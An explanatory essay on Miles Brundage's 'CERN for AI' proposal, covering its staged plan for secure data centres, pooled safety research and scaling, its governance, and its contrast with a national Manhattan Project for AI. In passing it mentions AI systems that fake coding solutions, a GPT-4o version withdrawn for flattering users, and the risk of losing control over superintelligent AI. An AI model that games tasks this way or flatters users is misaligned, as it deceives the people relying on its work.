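# Miles Brundage's proposal for a "CERN for AI"

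## What did Miles Brundage propose, and why?

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international project in which many countries and companies would build the most capable artificial intelligence together, for civilian use, instead of racing each other. The name comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run jointly since the 1950s. People have used the phrase for quite different schemes. The American policy researcher Miles Brundage described one at length in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* in December 2024 and presented it as a scenario that deserves serious study.

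Brundage had just left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, after more than six years. He had led its policy research and ended as senior adviser on "AGI readiness", meaning how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Fortune (2024) reported his departure on 24 October. Brundage explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he left because OpenAI limited what he could publish, he wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased, and he felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he had to say. In the same post, he complained that existing ideas about international competition over AI were either bad or vague, and gave "CERN for AI" as an example of a vague one.

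Brundage gave the lecture as a guest in Berkeley's introductory AI course. He filed the part about a CERN for AI under "spicy takes", and afterwards he mainly regretted not preparing it better. The post that followed is more than 10,000 words long. It dates from after 5 December 2024, because a footnote mentions the launch of ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI began selling that day.

### CERN and the definitions

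Brundage describes CERN in one sentence, as a group of countries that built expensive scientific instruments and manage them together. In Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, lists the arrangements it says made CERN succeed. Governments founded CERN by a treaty that commits them to long-term funding, so its projects can outlast any one government by decades. All the money is public, which keeps industry from steering the work. No single state controls CERN, since each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.

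According to Seifert's informal essay on CERN's origins, the twelve founding states took more than four years to get from a speech in December 1949 to a ratified convention. Seifert also infers that the United States backed the laboratory because accelerators without reactors would advance science and delay European bombs. If that is right, CERN was easy to share partly because its founders left out the part of nuclear science with military value. By contrast, a joint project on frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) would have to pool technology that already has military and commercial value.

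CERN's timetable would also be too slow. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. An organisation that took as long to found as CERN would not be ready by then. Brundage's project would instead begin with a few members and grow.

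Brundage gives three definitions of a "CERN for AI", which he calls consistent. In the main one, it develops AI for global and civilian uses and over time becomes the leading developer of advanced capabilities. On the lecture slide, it is a worldwide scientific community that pools resources to build and run centralised AI infrastructure openly, for civilian rather than military purposes. In the introduction to the post, it is a single development effort, possibly spread over several sites, that pools the resources of many countries and companies so that the technology is secure, safe and in the global interest.

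Brundage's three definitions differ in emphasis more than he suggests. A shared computing centre where academics run experiments would meet the definition on the slide. The other two describe a project that develops AI itself, and the main one also requires the project to overtake everyone else.

All three leave a good deal open, as Brundage points out himself:

- which countries would belong, and how many
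- what would induce companies and governments to join
- whether the project would be a government agency or, say, a non-profit that governments pay for
- who would take decisions, large and small
- who could sell what the project invents
- how far existing companies would disappear into it, since it could start from scratch under governments or grow out of private industry, and could absorb frontier development or run alongside it

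In the rest of the post, Brundage settles some of this for one version of the project. Its members would secure chips and data centres, pool their safety research, scale up capabilities together and then distribute the results, roughly in that order. He limits the project to the most capable systems and does not expect it to replace private companies entirely. He wants the United States to lead it and every country to join eventually. He leaves commercial rights unsettled, writing that he had a few thoughts about them but ran out of energy.

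### Other people's versions

Most other proposals for a "CERN for AI" call for either a research laboratory or a developer of frontier systems, and the type of institution determines what it could do about an AI race.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus envisioned an international, neutral laboratory that would work on AI safety. The *CERN for AI* page of Cairne, formerly CLAIRE, lists 2023 articles that include an essay by Marcus on AI oversight and a letter in the Financial Times that dismissed talk of a CERN for AI as rhetoric. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, also describes a laboratory, which might bring in researchers from countries short of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. To study the safety of frontier models, it would need privileged access to companies' models and training data. That dependence is the weak point of the laboratory version,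 because the companies would keep building at their own pace and the laboratory could study only what they let it see.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used "CERN for AI" to mean something much closer to Brundage's plan. It described a scientific megaproject that would bring frontier training runs into one facility, alongside a separate agency for monitoring and verification.

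European plans for a CERN for AI have moved from supporting science and academia towards building frontier models. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki noted that members of Ursula von der Leyen's new team at the European Commission had the job of making the idea a reality, and that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on AI in science and academia. (Max Reddel also commented on a draft of Brundage's post.) The more ambitious version in the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* would give Europe the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models, for growth, security and strategic autonomy. This would add another frontier developer, whereas Brundage wants fewer.

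Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, returned to the theme at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would favour a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," Hassabis replied, and he described an old dream that people would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near, in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). This sounds more like Brundage's merger than Chatham House's laboratory, since it concerns the developers themselves. But the hard part is getting every rival to agree to stop, and Chang asked only about a case in which they already had. Hassabis also didn't say who would train what.

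### Three arguments for pooling

Brundage's moral argument starts from the claim that AI more intelligent than people will be the most important technology anyone has created, and that it may threaten everyone, including the great majority who have no part in making it. He adds that people exposed to such a risk deserve a share of the benefits as compensation. He concludes that a cooperative arrangement among companies and governments, accountable to all of humanity, should develop the most dangerous AI, rather than a company pursuing profit or a government pursuing its national interest.

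The premises don't fully support the conclusion. A state could in principle compensate people by taxing a private developer and distributing the money. The case for shared control also needs the premise that people who bear a risk should have a say in how large it is. Brundage accepts this premise, and wants public discussion of whether, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for the next tier of capability. But strict rules agreed among governments might also give people that say. So there is a decent case that AI developers should answer to more people than their shareholders, but the argument doesn't settle whether they should merge.

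Brundage also argues that expertise is too scattered. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI aligned with human values and intentions as it grows more intelligent, or how to stop a capable thief from stealing it. The people best at solving these problems are spread across many competing organisations in several countries, so the best security engineer helps only one project, perhaps not the one with the most capable system. In the lecture, Brundage compared this to a world where the law or mistrust keeps builders from teaming up, so one person puts up each building without the time or skills to do it well. In this world, award-winning architects warn that a construction mistake could kill everyone.

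The premise about ignorance looks sound. In the 2025 chapter, Brundage cites researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who found that frontier companies were years away from being able to defend reliably against sophisticated state attackers. He also mentions AI systems that write what they predict a person will accept as a solution to a coding problem, without solving it.

It is less certain that pooling would help, and Brundage concedes that people can reasonably disagree about it. Mowshowitz (2024), summarising the post in the newsletter *AI #94*, lists the familiar objections, including that big joint projects are slow and bureaucratic and that a merged one creates a single point of failure. Mowshowitz replies to the second objection that the present arrangement has many points of failure. Which arrangement is worse depends on the kind of failure. If one theft or one runaway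 system is enough to cause a catastrophe, one well-staffed project is probably safer than five laboratories where it could happen. But five teams with different methods are more likely to notice a danger that a single team would overlook.

The strongest argument for a single project is that it would have breathing room. Several companies are now about equally capable, and one that takes time for safety work may fall behind, though nobody knows how steep the tradeoff between safety and capability will eventually be. If development moved into one project far ahead of the others, that project could pause to fix a safety problem without losing its lead, and a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether.

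There is some evidence for the pressure Brundage describes, though only from a handful of cases. In the 2025 chapter he points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He adds that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes delayed a release for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of this change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. He cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered its users.

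The argument also assumes a large lead, and Brundage's own later writing undercuts that assumption. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model inspired by OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Brundage told Schneider (2025) that R1 came out an estimated two months after o1. About a week later, he wrote in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that this was normal. During his time at OpenAI, other companies had matched each advance within a few years at most, and typically within months, and latecomers typically spent much less. He concluded that the United States would not have a monopoly on superhuman AI. By April, in *New Article with Grace Werner*, he was writing of "the impossibility of an AGI monopoly".

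Those were the leads of single companies, whose rivals could read published research and hire people who had worked on it. A project that merged several of the leaders, pooled their compute and kept some of its methods secret might stay ahead for longer. If the United States and China both joined, there might be no rival close enough to worry about, but if China stayed out, the project could end up hurrying much as the companies do now. Brundage accepts that the number and competence of the outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down.

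A lead also helps only against rivals who would otherwise overtake the leaders. If some fixed level of capability is enough to design a new biological weapon, a reckless group that reaches it two years after the leaders is still dangerous. Brundage finds this possibility hard to rule out, so he argues that the project should use its more advanced systems to help protect society in the meantime.

Being ahead also doesn't make developers cautious. The companies' policies offer some hope, because the exception in them depends on what rivals do and would serve no purpose if those rivals worked together. But governments and companies would have joined for revenue, prestige and access to advanced AI, and they might well grow impatient. Brundage expects progress to speed up once they pool their work on capabilities. He relies on milestones and risk limits that the members would agree on beforehand,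 and the members would have to keep to them even when doing so hurt their interests.

Delay may also carry risks. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states must guess at each other's progress, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. An open international project would at least reduce the guessing, which is a reason to prefer Brundage's kind of slowdown to a secret one.

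### Brundage's own doubts

Brundage wrote that he was not totally sure this was the right overall plan for frontier AI, and that he would not fully defend even the version he preferred. He was unsure whether to keep the name "CERN for AI", which he liked only slightly better than "Manhattan Project for AI", with its national and military overtones. He also gave the idea a low "policy readiness level" because no one had developed a proposal that was ready to carry out. He was thinking of starting an organisation to work on that.

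At the lecture, a student asked why the idea was controversial. Brundage answered that it could go against some parties' interests, but in the post he called this a "pretty mediocre answer". He thought it was bad form to explain away other people's opinions as bias. It was also unclear whether the project would hurt the industry, since some versions might sink AI companies' shares and others might suit the companies well. And his answer contradicted what he had said elsewhere in the discussion. He had called for more people to flesh out good versions of the idea, assuming that better details would bring more support. He later decided the right answer was that nobody had produced a detailed plan that addressed the natural worries about feasibility, especially whether it would fit the incentives of companies and countries. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and wanted people to make such proposals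 concrete first and then find out whether they make sense.

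## How would the project work, and who would control it?

Brundage's plan has four steps, starting with secure chips and data centres, then joint safety research, then scaling AI well past human intelligence, and finally distributing the results. The steps would overlap, since members could test safety measures at every level of capability and start negotiating commercial terms early. But Brundage wants members to do as much of the security and safety work as possible before anyone pools capabilities.

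Brundage also calls this the "5-4-5 Plan", after its targets on three scales: level 5 security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then level 4 safety, then level 5 capabilities. Each target is the top of its scale. The security scale comes from RAND. Brundage only links to the other two, without naming or explaining them, so readers can't tell from the post alone what level 4 safety would require, even though members are supposed to know how to reach it before they scale up.

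### Step 1: secure chips and data centres

RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 most professionals who attack opportunistically. A system at level 3 can probably also stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and one at level 4 most standard operations by leading state hackers. The strongest of these hackers can run more than a hundred such operations a year. A system at level 5 withstands even the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which takes its terms from RAND, describes these attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, eavesdropping and an armed break-in.

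Brundage wants governments to push for more secure chips. When he wrote, some chips had a protected area that made it harder to steal a model, but it was too small for a full-sized model, and companies queuing for Nvidia's products had little power to demand better. He also proposes joint research on data centres, because no existing one was both large and secure. Finally, somebody would have to keep testing the project's security by trying to break in. The National Security Agency could do this if the American government were central to the project.

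This step comes first because otherwise thieves, some of them reckless, would probably steal whatever the members achieved by pooling their capabilities. Brundage would consider the step successful once nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. He also wants protection against sabotage, leaks and unauthorised use. RAND's levels cover only the theft and copying of weights, so a project could reach level 5 and still be vulnerable to tampering.

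Some of this work has started without a CERN for AI. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, are helping the group draw up a technical roadmap. Brundage wanted governments and companies to aim for level 5 whether or not a collaboration followed.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that get more capability from the same compute, are harder to guard than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They are also valuable, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained two years'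 worth of secrets could match a given performance with roughly an eighth of the compute.

Brundage suggests a trial of segmentation, in which each person learns only some of the secrets, so that a single leaker can do only limited damage. But the project also has to earn outsiders' trust, and he wants the world to be confident that staff would quickly expose the leadership if it lied about who could use the technology. Segmentation could make this harder, because staff who know only their own part may not recognise the lie. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also make compartmentalisation their central principle, and at the two highest levels of protection they expect measures such as shielded facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A project run that way would look much like a weapons programme to a foreign government.

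Brundage concedes that segmentation may prove "a bridge too far", in which case the project would have to rely on having more compute than its rivals. The project could probably keep its training methods secret and still be open about who has access to a system and who can change its goals, which Brundage says should be very clear. This would reduce the conflict between secrecy and openness but not remove it, because an inspector who wants to know why a model behaves as it does may need to know how the developers trained it.

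### Step 2: joint safety research and a plan for scaling

Good security would let the project bring in outside scientists. Brundage mentions interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model. Outsiders mostly had to do this research on openly available models that lagged behind the best ones, and the project could give them supervised access to the most advanced ones. It would also set large numbers of AI systems to work on safety research, and supervising those systems would be practice for step 3. The companies would also merge their separate scaling policies, which set out when to test and what safeguards to add, into one. Brundage puts all this before the scaling because things could easily go wrong if capabilities rose sharply and nobody had a clear safety plan.

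He also wants mutual red teaming, in which each company's experts try to make the other companies' systems fail. In 2024, companies red-teamed their own systems and hired individuals and small organisations to help, but generally gave competitors no more access than any customer. They have since moved a little towards his proposal. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the findings. In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had almost agreed to do this under contract. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface, but not to unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to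 Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the formal contracting stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

Even if they had signed, this would have fallen well short of step 2. It offered roughly the access Brundage had complained about, and the testers would have found faults only after customers were using the models. The main gains would have been a binding agreement and a planned series of tests.

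Ehsan, a commentator, guesses at two obstacles to companies testing each other's models. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. And a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning may face enormous liability if something goes wrong. Both problems would arise in Brundage's plan, because the members would still be competitors during step 2 and would combine their capabilities only in step 3. Ehsan argues that if a rule required every company to accept testing, the first to do so would at least not be the only one with a record of warnings against it.

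The single scaling policy does not exist yet either. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* described talks that could lead to one. On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that two of the six, Anthropic and OpenAI, had sought significant control over what external evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A collaboration that included such companies would also try to control what outsiders publish.

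### Steps 3 and 4: scaling up and sharing the results

In step 3, the members would work on making AI more capable. They couldn't scale up everything, so they would use the safety methods from step 2 to help pick one or a few systems. They might spread one training run over several data centres, move engineers onto the chosen systems and combine their algorithmic secrets. They would test again whenever compute or capability had grown by an agreed amount. By the end, Brundage expects AI that can at least outperform any human organisation on any well-specified task that a computer can perform.

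Brundage gives three reasons to expect faster progress at this point. No company has close to a majority of the relevant compute, so a merged project could train much larger systems. Companies are fairly often surprised by each other's new results, which suggests each knows things the others don't. And the project could move compute from automated safety research to capabilities. This last reason is uncomfortable because it would take resources away from safety just as the systems became more dangerous, though Brundage assumes the safety work is going smoothly by then.

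Brundage calls step 3 the most dangerous if the members are careless, but he thinks even a fairly reckless version may be safer than scaling without a concerted effort to prepare. That is plausible only if the first two steps have gone well. Otherwise the members would have pooled their compute and secrets without the caution that was supposed to justify doing so.

Timing is also a problem, because Brundage doesn't propose to halt progress during steps 1 and 2, when companies would go on improving their own systems. His sequence therefore controls when the members pool their resources, but has much less effect on when dangerous capabilities appear. A company could build a dangerous system before the secure data centres were finished.

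Step 4 is to distribute the benefits. The project could apply its best AI to problems in medicine or energy and publish the answers. It could also let people around the world use that AI remotely, perhaps with usage limits, and offer freer access to weaker versions, such as smaller models trained to imitate it. Some models could run in secure data centres abroad. The project might even publish weights for anyone to download, which gives the widest access but can't be undone.

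This step comes last because it depends on what the others produce, and because Brundage expects superhuman, well-aligned AI to help with the difficult choices. He wants people to see some benefits sooner, and commercial products and scientific results from the earlier steps would help maintain political support. He also worries that recipients could retrain a model to do harm, so they might need content filters and monitoring as well. But requiring these everywhere could become paternalistic or authoritarian, and he would rather keep the project's ambitions narrow.

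### How the members could get started

Brundage would begin with small commitments. Company A might give 1% of its compute, company B might then give 1%, A might raise its share to 3%, and so on. If B didn't respond, A would have lost very little. He would combine this with conditional commitments, which bind those who sign only once enough others have signed.

In an invented example, five companies own equal amounts of compute, and each can sign a pledge to contribute 3% of it. The pledges take effect only if at least four companies sign before the deadline. With four signatures, the project gets compute equal to 12% of what one company owns, while with only three, nobody has to contribute.

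The pledge removes the fear of being the only one to contribute, but the fifth company can still keep all its compute while the others divert some of theirs. The members would also need a way to check that everyone had contributed. At 3% the project would be tiny, since each member would keep 97% of its compute. With four equal members, the project would match one member's private compute only when each had pledged 20%. Brundage hopes a good process would have no single moment at which anyone takes a major risk. That seems right for the first few rounds, but later the members would be giving up their ability to compete alone, and a record of keeping 1% pledges might not reassure them much.

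Even modest cooperation could run into antitrust law, which forbids many agreements among competitors. Brundage, who notes that he isn't a lawyer, suspected that governments would have to grant special permission, because the law has no exception for safety. That now looks like a good guess. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with its top competitors on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that some safety conversations would need a waiver. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies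 knew the legal risk. The allegations are unproven, but they concern much looser cooperation than a merger of frontier development.

### Who would control it?

If the project succeeded, it would have the most capable AI in the world, and whoever controlled the project might gain enormous power over everyone else. Brundage thinks AI already carries a high risk of concentrating power, and that a badly designed CERN for AI could greatly increase that risk.

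Brundage replies that where the capability is located and who controls it are separate questions. CERN already separates them, and governments make electricity companies serve the public because such companies tend towards monopoly. He suggests that governments and the public should help set the rules for how AI systems behave and how much risk to accept. More serious decisions would need approval from a wider range of people, much as American states must ratify constitutional amendments. Perhaps people chosen at random should make some decisions, since their only stake would be wanting humanity to thrive.

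Choosing people at random partly addresses a problem with voting. A member with its own secret AI project could vote to delay the collaboration while that project caught up. Randomly chosen people would be less likely to have such a motive, but they would depend on the project's experts to explain the choices. Brundage doesn't say who would pick those experts.

Brundage leaves most of the project's governance rules unspecified. He doesn't say whether companies would vote alongside countries, whether those that contributed more compute would have more votes, or which decisions would need a majority and which a consensus. He says the project should replace its leaders if necessary, but not who could dismiss them.

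The hardest question is what would happen if the country hosting the data centres ignored a vote. No authority can make the United States follow rules the way a government can make an electricity company follow them. CERN doesn't raise the same problem, because a state would gain little power by seizing a particle accelerator. RAND's security levels only partly address this risk, because the analysis behind them mostly assumes a foreign thief. RAND warns that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

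Step 1 could help here. RAND's level 3 measures already require several people to authorise sensitive access to weights. If the project spread that authority over several countries and built it into the hardware, a host government couldn't copy or use the system in secret. It could still send in soldiers, but everyone would know. This is the most convincing way to make Brundage's separation work, but it needs much more detail than he gives.

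### Bureaucracy, and what happens if safety lags

Brundage acknowledges that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, as government agencies, international bodies and non-profits all can. To reduce that risk, he would give decision-makers the right incentives and avoid voting rules that let the most reluctant member determine how fast the project moves. He would also keep the project out of work that others do better. For example, it shouldn't try to make chips if it had no hope of making better ones than private companies.

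This is sensible advice about the size of the project, but it doesn't settle how the project would make decisions. Requiring wider approval for grave decisions would protect against abuse of power, but it would probably also cause delays. The project could require broad agreement to scale up and let a small group order a stop. But a member with a secret project might then use the stop to gain time, which is the abuse Brundage wants to prevent. He also says people should discuss beforehand how to wind the collaboration down gracefully if it fails, but he doesn't suggest how. That would be difficult to work out, because somebody would have to take charge of the weights, the chips and the secrets.

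The members might also find that they couldn't make the systems safe enough to meet their own risk limit. In that case, Brundage says, they could "slow down for a bit" during or after step 2, or partway through step 3. A large lead would make this easier, though only for a time. Meanwhile, the staff and data centres could work on useful applications of systems that were already safe. Members would probably accept a pause more easily if they were still getting something for their money.

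Brundage doesn't say who could order the pause, or what the members should do if outsiders caught up before anyone had solved the problem. In that case, the members would have to either accept more risk than they had agreed to or give up the lead. He concedes that a CERN for AI would not be enough on its own here, and claims only that it would leave the world better placed if the members carried it out well.

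*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project keep checking whether it is on course to control systems more intelligent than people, and that it stay able to abandon rapid development if the evidence no longer supports it. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, when compute passed set thresholds and when worrying capabilities appeared, and would have formal, protected ways to dissent. Brundage's milestones and whistleblowing processes could serve some of the same purposes. But his plan treats a safety failure mainly as a delay to step 4, and the members would need to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop altogether.

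## How does it differ from an American Manhattan Project for AI?

In November 2024, a few weeks before Brundage published his post, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a government programme to reach AGI first. The Commission, which advises Congress on China, put this at the top of its 32 recommendations for the year, according to MeriTalk. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" (Washington Times, 2024), named after the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb, and defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain. It wanted Congress to allow multi-year contracts with companies, and the Pentagon to give the work a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence orders.

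The Commission's plan was less like the original Manhattan Project than its name suggests. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would work through contracts with AI companies and that the executive branch would settle the details. Money is also less of an obstacle than it was in the 1940s. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion, adjusted for inflation, while investors in Stargate, a private venture, promised at least $100 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure. A national programme would mainly add priority access to scarce equipment, tighter secrecy and central direction.

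### The case for a national lead

Kuiken argued that if someone is going to have AGI, it should be the American government. "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," he said. He thought the United States should expect China's progress to surprise it and shouldn't rely on its intelligence agencies to warn it. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, worried less about light regulation than about complacency while China surged ahead.

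Other advocates make a stronger military claim. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against a race, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, to give its owners a decisive military advantage. Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". If they are right, a country that held back while its rival went ahead might permanently lose the ability to defend itself.

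A national programme needs no foreign government's consent, so it could start sooner than an international one. But its advocates have to explain what China would do while the programme was under way.

### Brundage's comparison

Neither "CERN for AI" nor "Manhattan Project for AI" has an agreed definition, so Brundage said the difference depends on what people mean by them. In his view, "Manhattan Project" emphasizes national aims and military uses, while "CERN" emphasizes global aims and civilian uses. The two might also involve different countries to different degrees. He expected both to need close cooperation between government and companies on safety and security, with much of the security work at the start. He added that few people who use the term "Manhattan Project" seem to want as much secrecy as the original had.

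Brundage didn't reject every Manhattan Project for AI, and wrote that he would have more of an opinion if he saw a detailed proposal. But he preferred American leadership of a civilian project to a more military kind. He thought the starting point mattered, and he hoped AI could have a better one than nuclear technology because companies created frontier AI, not governments and armies.

The two projects would be hard to tell apart in their early years, because in either one the American government might be helping to secure data centres and sending its own hackers to test them. Brundage recognised that such help could amount to, or look like, a takeover by the national security agencies, so he wanted the government to say openly that a crash effort on security was meant to prepare for something like a CERN for AI. Saying so would help, but a later president could keep the secure data centres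 and drop the international part. Foreign members would need real authority over the project before they could rely on the government's statement.

Who controls the project may be a more important difference than the civilian label. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release powerful models, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A national project would take decisions away from the chief executives, but it might give them to an equally small group. Katzke and Futerman warn that anyone who controlled an AI capable of defeating foreign armies would also be more powerful than institutions at home. Brundage's plan aims to spread that power across countries and the public, although he did not specify most of the rules.

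### Military uses

Brundage left military work out of his proposal because CERN was his model and because he feared unsafe militarisation. But he considered several ways of dealing with military use, which he called one of the hardest parts of the proposal and one of those he was least sure about.

Governments could negotiate separate arms control agreements for less advanced AI, such as the systems that run autonomous weapons. Armed forces would still use AI, but within agreed rules. The collaboration's technology might help enforce those rules, for example through privacy-preserving surveillance that detects violations and undisclosed chip production. Brundage also wondered whether the project should include military work after all. It might develop defensive systems, and perhaps share them worldwide, so that no country could easily gain an offensive advantage.

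Including military work would make the plan much more like a Manhattan Project. It would also require separating defence from attack, which is often difficult. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts a perfect missile shield as a possible "superweapon", because a country that had one could attack without fearing retaliation.

But even a purely civilian project would carry risks. The AI that Brundage expects by the end of step 3 could presumably design weapons and break into networks. The project would be civilian only because its members restricted what the system could do, and they could change their minds. Brundage also suggests lending some of the technology to intelligence services to look for rogue projects (outside efforts to match or surpass the collaboration), as long as the members still saw the project as neutral. The countries under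 surveillance probably wouldn't consider it neutral.

### Why Brundage doesn't expect a monopoly

In the January 2025 post on DeepSeek's R1, Brundage ruled out an American monopoly because developers need only computing resources and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers. He saw no secret ingredient that America could protect forever. DeepSeek had managed with at most tens of thousands of high-end chips, and he expected it to get more, with a growing share made in China. He thought only a war ruinous to both sides could stop China entirely.

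Brundage accepted that the United States could lead, even by a very large margin if automated engineers set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. But he expected China to gain great military and economic power even in second place. He compared DeepSeek's R1 model to Sputnik, the first satellite, which proved that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, not that the Soviet Union was ahead overall.

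Three months later, in *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) added that America can't count on scaling forever, because ten times as much compute gives much less than ten times the performance. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because performance has no natural unit and a small improvement could matter a great deal. If one side's system finds a flaw in a network that the other side's system misses, it may not matter that their test scores are close.

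Brundage and Werner's more worrying argument is that China might react dangerously to an American bid for dominance. If the Chinese leadership came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or merge China's AI efforts into a national champion. It could probably also build an enormous data centre faster than the United States could. Brundage and Werner didn't think Beijing saw AI as a threat to its survival yet, so their argument depends on predicting the behaviour of a government whose deliberations outsiders can't see.

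Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by accepting the assumptions behind a race. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped wouldn't start a nuclear war. The project would be hard to hide because of its size. And if its builders lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower's army, they would be in as much danger as their enemies.

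Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather that both held back and races only because it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement would be much easier to keep in a trust dilemma, since neither side would want to break it if it could see the other complying.

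The argument shows that racing is dangerous if advocates of racing are right about how much the winner would gain. Whether it persuades governments depends on how likely they think war and loss of control are. A president who was confident that China would back down and that American engineers could control the system might still prefer to race.

Brundage still favored competing with China. In the R1 post, he called for tighter export controls on AI chips and more support for the agency that enforces them. He thought the controls mattered more than ever, partly because models like R1 need a lot of compute to run as well as to train. With Werner, he recommended competing hard while cooperating on shared dangers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines. He and Werner also suggested that the American government fix security holes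 in widely used open-source code to show that its leadership could benefit everyone.

These policies conflict somewhat. Export controls are meant to slow China down, and Chinese leaders may not believe that a country restricting their access to chips has no wish to dominate them. Brundage and Werner admit that the controls only postpone a powerful Chinese AI industry and have pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. The best argument for the controls is that they allow time to reach an agreement, so they are hard to justify if nobody uses that time to negotiate.

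### Does the 2024 plan still work?

The 2024 plan needs a large lead to get its breathing room. This doesn't strictly contradict the claim that nobody will have a monopoly, because a large lead can be temporary.

By a rough calculation, the project's lead might last a little over two years. That is how long a rival with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would take to match the project's present performance, if better methods kept halving the compute needed every eight months, as in the past. The rival would catch up sooner if it bought more chips, and later if the project kept its best new methods secret. Two years is far longer than o1's lead over R1, but it may not be enough to solve alignment.

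Brundage expected a longer lead over China, even if China stayed out and eventually matched the project's compute, because the collaboration would be a "sponge" for ideas from around the world and share only some of them outside. China would rely on a smaller pool of talent and whatever it could steal. This is plausible, but it depends on keeping secrets inside a large international organisation, and Brundage was unsure how far that was possible.

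The danger of provoking China is harder to deal with. Brundage wanted the United States and its close allies involved early, along with the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. If China wasn't a member, it might see the project as an American bid for dominance backed by other countries, and the further ahead the project got, the more alarmed China would be. The members would get their breathing room in much the way Brundage and Werner later warned against.

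Brundage could reply that his project would be civilian and fairly open, share its benefits and welcome China. Those are real differences from a secret military programme, but they are promises about what the members would do with a lead. China would have to trust the members to keep these promises once they no longer needed its cooperation.

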